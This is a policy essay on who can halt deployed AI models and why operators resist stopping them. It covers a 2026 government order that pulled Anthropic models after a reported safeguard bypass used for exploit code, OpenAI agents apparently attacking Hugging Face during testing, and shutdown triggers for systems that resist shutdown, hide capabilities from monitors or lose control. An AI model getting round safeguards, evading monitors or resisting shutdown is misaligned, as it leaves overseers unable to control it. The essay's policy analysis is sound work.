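Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the model on March 11, 2019, the day after the second crash, and Europe's regulator followed on March 12. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, grounded it on March 13. Perez notes that it was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to do so. The FAA's order took effect immediately, before investigators had found the cause. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing.

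A delay of two days is weak evidence of reluctance, and the FAA said it had been waiting for data that linked the two crashes. The FAA had a better chance to act after the first crash, in October 2018. That December, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and relied on pilots to handle the fault while Boeing worked on new software. The agency did not depend on ticket sales, but grounding the aircraft would have cast doubt on its own decision to certify it.

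The grounding had no end date. The FAA lifted it in November 2020, after approving new software and pilot training, and published a list of corrections that every aircraft needed "before further flight". Airlines knew what they had to do, and they didn't have to wait for the crash investigations to finish. Boeing and its customers bore the cost of the 20-month grounding, and Boeing compensated some of the airlines.

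In 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, but the agency agreed to a later date than it had wanted. Cracks had appeared around the nozzles in the lids of similar reactors, and the NRC wanted the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by December 31, which Davis-Besse would have to shut down to do. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring, and the two sides settled on February 16, 2002. In March, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure coolant.

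That December, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the postponement was due in large part to a desire to spare FirstEnergy's finances, and that the agency seemed to require absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant. The NRC's chairman disputed the report. A regulator should count the electricity the public would lose in a shutdown, but much of the owner's loss would have been other generators' gain. If the inspector general was right, the NRC gave weight to the operator's private cost of stopping, which a government should avoid when deciding whether to order a stop.

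The NRC had also relied on bad information. In a 2006 agreement with prosecutors, FirstEnergy accepted that employees had knowingly misled the agency about the condition of the reactor and the quality of past inspections, and paid $28 million. The plant could not restart until the NRC gave its approval in March 2004.

In May 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling across the Gulf of Mexico for six months. Companies that served the rigs sued, and in June a federal judge blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The judge objected that the department had treated every deepwater rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect, which it lifted in October for companies that met new safety rules. An appeals court later found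 that reissuing the moratorium was not contempt, because the judge had blocked only the first version.

During the moratorium, drillers could not take deepwater work in the Gulf from one another, but rigs left for other waters, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs, while the government estimated 8,000 to 12,000 in 2010. A sector-wide stop applies only to companies that the government can reach, and an AI customer can switch to a foreign model much faster than a drilling company can move a rig.

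### The order of June 12, 2026

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began on the evening of Thursday, June 11, when Amazon called officials to say that its researchers had got past the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details.

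The models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out. Anthropic received the written legal order at 5:21 p.m. and complied in less than five hours, cutting off users by about 10 p.m.

As an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, Amazon had financial reasons to keep the model running, so its call is some evidence that it took the danger seriously. But Amazon also develops its own models, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the call. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

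#### Whether answering a question is an export

The June order was a letter under export law. According to Just Security, a website on national-security law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and has done this fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

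The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cited two provisions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines both. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries that includes Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

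Even if the models count as controlled technology, it is doubtful that using one is an export. Export rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify, but a customer who types a question gets only an answer, not the weights or source code. The government could reply that customers can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unpersuasive because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, and the rules don't treat giving the program to a foreigner as an export.

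Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible, because some dangerous answers might themselves count as technology. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it. A lawsuit filed on June 23 made a similar argument. The government lifted the order a week later.

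Anthropic had to cut off Americans too, because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a ban could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

#### The case for each side

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's case. He said a trusted partner had shown that a bypass could help make a working cyber weapon. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and according to Sacks, it refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause in access would have prevented the episode.

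Anthropic said the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said applying this standard to every developer would halt all new releases. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask.

Later tests mostly support Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but government researchers who examined its safeguards agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. If the results are right, the order prevented little harm, because anybody who wanted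 this help could get it from another model.

The government couldn't have known all that on the Friday afternoon. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concludes that there was no real bypass but still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down when officials asked. If it had paused for a day or two while both sides tested Amazon's report, it might have avoided an 18-day outage. Anthropic's refusal fits the inequality, since the company would have borne the whole cost of a pause, but a company that had looked at the evidence and found the alarm false would probably have refused too.

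#### How the models came back

No restart condition was public when the models went offline, and Anthropic and the government worked one out over the following two weeks. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government approved Mythos 5 on June 26 for a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

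Besides a filter, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, assign staff to work with government evaluators, set up teams for shared government priorities and provide computing power for government research. The FAA's list for the 737 MAX, by contrast, contained only corrections to the aircraft and its operation. Some of Anthropic's promises may well improve safety, but they go far beyond the reported bypass, and it is hard to tell which of them the company would have made if its best models had been online. An official who decides when service resumes can ask for a great deal if nobody has written down the conditions beforehand.

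### What the AI Act provides

The European Union's AI Act divides the decision to stop an AI system among several parties. Article 14(4)(e) requires suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to build in a stop button, but no public authority has the power to press it.

Article 26(5) requires a company using an AI system to suspend its own use and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Perez objects that the company judges for itself whether it has such a reason, with no independent means of finding the risk. A bank that suspects its credit-scoring system of serious errors would still have to weigh the lost business against a danger it can't measure. The article turns a voluntary stop into a legal duty, which should help when the evidence is plain,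 but it leaves doubtful cases to the company.

National authorities can order a supplier to withdraw a system and give it up to 15 working days to comply. That could be far too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

Under Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider of general-purpose models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. FutureSearch forecast annualised revenue of $93 billion for Anthropic. A fine of 3 percent of that would be about $2.8 billion, more than a three-day stop like the one in the invented example would cost.

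The Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 since August 2, 2026. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to high-risk systems from the same date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules until December 2027 at the latest for most systems. The two duties may not bind anyone yet.

### California's vetoed bill

California came close to requiring an off-switch two years before Congress took up the idea. Under SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, developers of the largest models would have needed the ability "to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they could begin training. The shutdown would have had to cover the training run, the finished model and every version of it that the developer controlled. In some circumstances, companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed the same capability.

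SB 1047 would have required developers to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. Developers would still have made the decision themselves. A written trigger is harder to argue with during an emergency than a general promise to be careful, but each developer would have written its own, despite having the most to lose from a shutdown.

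Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. R Street, a think tank that favours limited regulation, quotes Newsom's complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems, regardless of how people used them. This complaint seems a better argument against the bill's other requirements than against an off-switch, which a developer would rarely need for harmless uses.

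Under SB 53, the incident-reporting law California passed in 2025, developers send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Perez notes that the law doesn't specify what the recipient should do with such a report, and it gives nobody the power to halt the model. The nearest thing to a stop in American AI law is a rule in California's AI Transparency Act, which requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated.

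### The AI Kill Switch Act

The federal bill would give the decision to a government official. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. A system is covered only if the company running it also offers it to others through an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days to issue the rules and would update them every year.

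Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any one of these events would qualify:

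- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check this, for instance by inspecting the site. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue.

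#### Would the penalties be enough?

Companies that broke the general rules would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and those that defied an order up to $20 million a day. For the firm in the invented example, three days of defiance would cost at most $60 million in penalties. With the $100 million it expects to pay in damages, the total would be $160 million, still less than the $240 million it would lose by stopping. Obeying would be cheaper only if the penalty exceeded about $47 million a day.

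Most companies would probably obey anyway, because the government could ask a court to enforce the order and a company that had ignored an official warning would fare badly in any later lawsuit. But the comparison suggests that Congress shouldn't rely on the fine alone, especially for companies much larger than this one. Based on FutureSearch's forecast, Anthropic could defy an order for about 140 days before the American penalty matched the maximum European one.

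#### What the triggers leave out

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Without this exception, developers would hesitate to look for dangerous behaviour. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so the bill may not cover the incident its sponsors cited. The draft dates from July 13, before the public knew about the attack. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exception ends when an agent escapes. Congress could easily add that limit to the text.

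The bill also would not have let the Secretary act in the dispute of June 12. Amazon's researchers had found a weakness in a safeguard, but nobody had died or lost $100 million, so there was no covered incident. But the last two triggers are very broad. Chatbots and agents fairly often pursue goals that nobody intended, usually harmlessly, and a strict reading would let the Secretary step in each time, as long as the response was proportionate.

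An order also depends on the government learning of the incident in time. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, much longer than California allows when lives are at risk.

The revenue threshold leaves out small companies, which are least deterred by the threat of damages. If they rent a model from a large developer, the Secretary could order the developer to suspend their accounts. A developer that publishes its model's weights without offering the model as a service would not be covered.

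The bill's supporters expect it to help the industry. One of them, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers. If so, companies hardly need a law to make them build a shutdown switch, but they may need one to make them use it, because customers who like having the switch available may still leave when somebody uses it.

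By October 5, at least eleven other members, two of them Republicans, had joined Lieu in sponsoring the bill, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. The bill is with a House subcommittee, and PolicyRisk listed no votes on it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez looked for stopping requirements in forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding ones in seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Some of the forty are not yet in force.

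The count makes such requirements look somewhat rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots with much the same content. Counting them as one gives seven out of 28. The list also includes voluntary standards and companies' own policies, which cannot bind anybody. But it leaves out several countries because they had no binding AI law to examine. Perez names the United Kingdom, Canada, India and Australia, among others, as of July 2026.

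Only EU law, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping the AI system itself. The others apply to a service or a customer's right to use it. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because every agency has the power and none in particular has prepared to use it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension.

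No instrument in the survey specifies who may approve a return to service or on what evidence. The table compares the main American and European provisions with the June order.

| Provision | Status in December 2026 | Who decides | What justifies a stop | How service resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 14(4)(e) | Enacted, may not apply until December 2027 | The person overseeing the system | That person's judgement | Not specified |
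| EU Article 26(5) | Enacted, may not apply until December 2027 | The company using the system | Reason to consider that it may present a risk | Not specified |
| EU Article 93(1)(c) | Enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission | The Commission's assessment | Not specified |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | The developer | Conditions it wrote in advance | Not specified |
| H.R. 9917 | In a House subcommittee | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Not specified, though the company can appeal |
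| June 2026 order | Lifted on June 30 | The Commerce Department | A security concern it did not explain | In stages, after negotiation |

In every case the operator and its customers bear the losses. None of these provisions compensates a company for a stop that proves unnecessary.

### Objections to a government switch

Hackers are less likely to seize a switch if officials have no remote control and must send an order to the company, as under H.R. 9917. An attacker would then have to deceive the company's staff. But staff under pressure can make mistakes, and in June the first demand came by telephone with a 90-minute deadline. A company that obeyed every urgent call would be easy to fool. Perez would have the company verify who is giving the order and whether that person has authority over the measure.

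Political misuse is a more serious objection after June. Anthropic was already in court with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) traces the shutdown partly to personality clashes and reports officials' complaints that the company had failed to "honor" a recent cybersecurity order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the shutdown. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. An official told Axios that this was because no other model had reached Mythos's level. That may be the reason, but it is less convincing because weaker models found the same flaws.

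None of this proves that the order was a punishment. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis accepts that it may have reflected a legitimate security concern, and rejects the idea that Washington was deliberately using a kill switch against its allies. But foreign customers lost a service by order of a government they can't vote out. An official who ignores their losses will stop a model too readily, just as an operator will if it ignores its users' losses.

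This kind of misuse can happen even without a formal shutdown power. In June, the US had no law for stopping AI models, so officials used export law, in a confidential letter that gave no specific reasons. A statute could at least require officials to give reasons. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process. Perez would require each order to state its reasons, specify the conditions for resuming service, allow prompt review and expire after a short period unless officials renewed it. H.R. 9917 provides for review and a report to Congress, but orders under it have no expiry date.

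Critics also complain that the triggers are vague. R Street notes that all software has flaws that need patching, and asks whether the government may now shut down an AI company whenever somebody reports one. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) write that it is dangerously unclear who would use the proposed switches, what they would shut off and when.

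Clearer triggers are possible. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of a bypass. It would measure how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. Companies that sell models have a reason to make such a scale lenient, so a government would need to set the threshold itself.

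Regulators could also use milder measures when the evidence is weak. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the US lacks both a standard way to assess security risks in advanced models and proportionate remedies for them. Car regulators have more options. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over a driver-assistance feature by sending them a software update, without taking any off the road. The same year, California suspended the permits of the driverless-taxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

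#### When the company holds the evidence

Lack of information is probably the hardest problem to solve. A hospital that uses an AI model can't inspect it, and regulators are only beginning to learn how, so both rely largely on what the developer tells them. Aviation regulators also depend on manufacturers, but airlines employ engineers who understand the aircraft, the law requires reports of safety problems, and independent investigators examine accidents.

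Testing before release helps only if the people who order a stop use the results. CEPA, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, points out that American and British evaluators had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch. Officials still had it taken offline about a day after a competitor's call, based on a report that Anthropic says it could have answered.

H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary demand documents and testimony, and Perez wants regulators and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to see the evidence. Such powers work best when officials already know what to ask for. The NRC had inspectors stationed at Davis-Besse and still accepted FirstEnergy's assurances. An operator has less influence over a shutdown when a regulator makes the decision. But if it expects the order to cost it $240 million, it has just as much reason as before to play down the danger, and it still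 writes most of the reports that the regulator reads.

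## Ways to make operators willing to stop

A regulator that depends on an operator's reports would have an easier job if the operator wanted to stop. In the invented example, stopping would save the firm $100 million in expected damages but cost it $240 million. The firm would stop only if somebody closed the $140 million gap or gave the decision to a person who doesn't compare those two figures.

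### Raising the cost of a missed stop

Making the firm pay for more of the harm raises *s*, its share in the inequality, and the firm would stop once *s* passed 60 percent. Firms pay for less than the full harm partly because some victims can't prove which system hurt them, so rules of evidence may matter as much as the size of awards. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, lets courts presume a defect and its role in the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that the European Commission has withdrawn a separate directive on AI liability and has no replacement for it.

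Victims also have to know whom to sue. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, sets out OpenAI's view that companies should have to give prompt written notice to any organisation that their models break into during development or testing. If such rules raised victims' chance of proving their case from 50 to 100 percent, and victims still recovered half of their losses, the firm's expected share of those losses would double to 50 percent, or $200 million. That would still be too little to make the firm stop.

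A fine can punish a missed stop even if no harm follows. In 2014 General Motors paid $35 million, then the legal maximum, for reporting a faulty ignition switch about a decade late, and a year later it paid $900 million to settle a criminal case. The company's compensation fund linked the fault to 124 deaths. To change the invented firm's decision, fines would have to cost it more than $140 million on average per missed stop. If the regulator caught one missed stop in five, each fine would have to exceed $700 million.

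Fining companies for ignoring alarms also gives them a reason to install fewer alarms, so the law would also have to require monitoring and protect the records.

Customers could write penalties into their own contracts, though courts may not enforce them. American courts generally allow only a reasonable estimate of the customer's loss. English courts may allow more if the clause protects a legitimate interest. Bauer argues that keeping people able to override an AI system could be such an interest, but knows of no court that has accepted this.

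#### When the disaster would ruin everyone

Tan's model of the race to artificial general intelligence suggests how large a penalty might have to be. In the model, fear of a shared catastrophe doesn't slow either developer, but a penalty on only the one that deploys could slow them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* puts the necessary penalty at twice what each developer would lose in the catastrophe, because the harm to society includes both developers' losses.

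In the earlier example, a catastrophe cost each developer $1 trillion, so the penalty would be $2 trillion. A developer would then deploy first only for a prize of at least $233 billion, at which the two developers together would break even. A $100 billion penalty would raise the minimum prize from about $11 billion to only $22 billion.

Nobody could collect a fine after the worst catastrophes. Tan therefore proposes that developers hand over the money in advance, to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. In the formula, however, the developer pays only if the system proves unsafe, which has a 10 percent chance in the example. A certain loss of $200 billion for deploying without a certificate would therefore deter a developer as much as the formula's $2 trillion.

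Few companies could deposit even $200 billion. Tan accepts that the full sum is unrealistic but points out that any deposit makes a developer somewhat more cautious. Deposits are more practical for ordinary emergencies. The firm in the invented example could deposit $150 million and lose it if it ignored an alarm that met conditions written in advance. Unlike damages, the deposit would still be available if the firm went bankrupt.

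#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can pay victims what a bankrupt company can't. If the law made the firm in the example carry $4 billion of insurance on top of the $5 billion it is worth, victims could recover 45 percent of their losses instead of 25 percent. But the insurer would pay the extra $4 billion, so the firm would still compare $100 million with $240 million and keep the model running.

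The insurer would want the firm to stop, because a 2 percent chance of paying $4 billion is an expected loss of $80 million. It could offer to pay part of the cost of a halt. Marine insurance has long worked this way, with shipowners required to take reasonable steps to prevent a loss and many policies reimbursing the expense. In this case, though, stopping would save the firm and its insurer $180 million together, less than the $240 million it would cost.

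American nuclear plants show that compulsory insurance is possible for very large accidents. Each site must carry $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives every owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. However, the owner of the damaged reactor pays only a small part of the shared bill, so it has less reason to shut down.

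AI companies may struggle to find an insurer. According to Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, exclusions for generative AI arrived in January 2026, which can leave a provider with only its own capital to back its promises. Insurers have few past losses from which to estimate the chance of a disaster. They would also have to monitor the system closely, because a policy sold without checks would do little to encourage caution.

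### Lowering the cost of stopping

Customers might sue a company that halts its model. If the invented firm had to cover its users' $60 million in losses, stopping would cost it $300 million in total. A safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions, could remove this extra cost. American law already protects websites that restrict access in good faith to material they consider objectionable. Contracts that excuse downtime give companies similar protection against claims from the customers who sign them.

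Neither measure would reduce the original $240 million, so the firm still wouldn't stop. A safe harbour is also open to abuse, because a company could cut off a competing customer and call this a safety measure. Protection could depend on the company recording its evidence before the halt, notifying a regulator the same day and treating equally exposed customers alike.

#### Paying companies to stop

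A government could pay the firm more than $140 million towards the cost of stopping. This might be a good bargain for the public, since stopping prevents $400 million in expected harm and costs society $150 million.

Governments do something similar when they pay farmers for poultry killed to contain bird flu. Britain compensates farmers only for birds that are healthy when officials cull them, so a farmer who waits to report an outbreak gets less. But compensation can reward carelessness. After repeated outbreaks on some American farms, the US government began requiring previously infected large farms to pass a biosecurity audit before it would pay them again.

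The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose that $30 million of testing before release would remove a one-in-five chance that the firm later has to stop. If stopping cost the firm the full $240 million, it would expect to lose $48 million without the testing, so the testing would be worth paying for. A government refund of $150 million would make the firm willing to stop, but it would also reduce the expected loss to $18 million, so the firm would skip the tests that could have prevented the problem.

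The government could pay firms only for shutdowns that turn out to be false alarms. With a 2 percent chance of harm, a refund of $143 million would be just enough to make the firm willing to stop, because the firm would receive it 98 percent of the time. A company whose model really was dangerous would get nothing, so it would have a reason to disguise a real fault as a false alarm. Somebody else would therefore have to investigate before the government paid. Even then, the refund would not encourage more accurate monitoring.

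#### Keeping customers on a backup

A backup can lower the cost of stopping without public money. If the firm could move everyone to an older model and avoid 60 percent of its losses, stopping would cost it $96 million, and it would stop. OpenAI had an older model to return to when it withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT. A backup doesn't help if it has the same flaw, so the firm has to test it for that flaw before relying on it.

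Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services running when an AI system stops. They would need to provide only a minimum set by law for each sector, such as enough staff and equipment to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. Existing rules for American hospitals, banks and electricity companies cover emergencies and recovery, but none requires them to be able to work without AI.

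These preparations would protect the public and make it easier for officials to order a stop. They would do less to persuade the operator to stop, because it could still lose its customers to a rival.

### Removing the switching loss

If all its rivals had to stop too, as stock exchanges do in a trading halt, the firm would lose only $90 million and would choose to stop. A government can order a joint stop, but companies that arrange one themselves may break competition law.

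Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains the problem under the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute. Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat some agreements as illegal without considering the reasons for them. An agreement to limit production is a standard example, and a joint pause by AI companies looks much like one.

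The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. In a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is low, but not much stops a rival from continuing. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict what the others could sell. Commitments, checks and penalties make a pause more effective, but they are evidence of an illegal agreement.

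A court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when a possible catastrophe threatens people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and separate suits by the states.

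Felstead writes about pauses in development. A joint halt of products already on sale might be harder to defend, since customers would lose a service they were paying for. But it might be easier to defend if it lasted three days and dealt with a demonstrated fault. Nobody has tested either argument in court.

#### Safer ways to coordinate

Companies could share a warning and let each decide what to do. In 2014 US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. A warning is enough if each firm wants to stop once it knows about the danger, but it won't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm does better by carrying on even when it knows the danger.

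Felstead suggests that antitrust authorities issue guidance on when they would weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it automatically. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have held an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Even with such guidance, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue. A law that required companies to stop under stated conditions would solve the problem more cleanly, because companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring.

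An intermediate option is a voluntary agreement that the federal government approves and supervises. The Defense Production Act gives companies that follow such an agreement a defence under competition law. The government used this provision in 2020 for an agreement on scarce medical supplies during the pandemic. A similar arrangement for AI could cover a list of emergencies and expire unless officials renewed it.

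AI companies have asked for help with coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says some forms of it are "legally challenging" and need government support. Lehane wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and says OpenAI will work on industry standards with or without the government. A legal exemption for such coordination would need close supervision, because the companies could also use it to keep out competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

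#### Letting a rival give back its gains

The rival could keep running and pay the profit it gained from the stop to the firm that stopped. Tan makes a similar proposal for the race to AGI, in which the winner shares its prize. With the earlier figures, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of the prize to keep either developer from deploying too early. In the invented example, the rival would have to return more than 93 percent of its $150 million gain to make the other firm stop.

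Under a pact American airlines made in 1958, an airline that gained passengers from a competitor's strike paid that competitor the extra revenue, minus expenses. Unions complained that this made strikes longer, because the grounded airline had less reason to settle. Congress effectively ended the pact in 1978. An AI company compensated in a similar way for shutting down its model might be slow to repair it, so the payments would have to shrink as the shutdown continued.

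### Moving the decision

Where engineers can measure the danger, an automatic stop takes the decision away from the people who would lose by stopping. Where they can't, a company can give the authority to someone with no revenue target. At American rocket ranges, a safety officer has traditionally been able to destroy a rocket that leaves its planned corridor. The officer works for the range, which doesn't depend on the success of that launch, and the limits are set beforehand. Many rockets now carry an automatic system that does this instead of the officer.

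An AI safety officer would have less clear evidence to act on than a rocket's position. The officer would also need protection from the chief executive, such as a fixed term that only independent directors could end early. Paying the officer in shares would create some financial reason not to order a stop. If a stop costs the company $240 million, or about 5 percent of its value, an officer with $1 million in shares would lose about $48,000 by ordering it.

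In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Perez, the accord recommends internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee, but does not mention halting a system. A company could comply fully without giving any of these groups the power to stop a model.

#### Protecting the staff who act

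California and Connecticut forbid leading AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their directors on it every quarter. Perez presents these laws as a way to uncover evidence.

They protect somebody who reports a danger, which is different from protecting the engineer who takes a popular product offline at five in the morning. A company could extend the protection to anyone who follows the emergency procedure, even if the alarm proves false. This would remove the worst penalty for the engineer but leave the company's $240 million loss unchanged. A manager who wants to protect revenue could still rewrite the procedure.

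#### Evaluators inside the company

Under Amodei's September proposal, outside evaluators would have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) includes embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation.

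In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, was getting this access and would publish its results. Anthropic also said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company.

The first results show the arrangement's usefulness and its limits. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't check the conclusions against it.

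An evaluator's report could publicize an operator's failure to shut down a system, making that failure more damaging to the operator. It could also give a regulator better evidence, but it would not by itself stop the system. Perez also objects that these arrangements are voluntary and rest on contracts, and argues for a legal right to inspect models, dispute the company's findings and get an answer from the regulator.

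Companies that choose their own evaluators may pick lenient ones. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposed rules would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer and would set up a system to rate and assign them. OpenAI's proposal is less specific. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that it described the override of state laws in far more detail than the danger thresholds or the institutions that would assess them.

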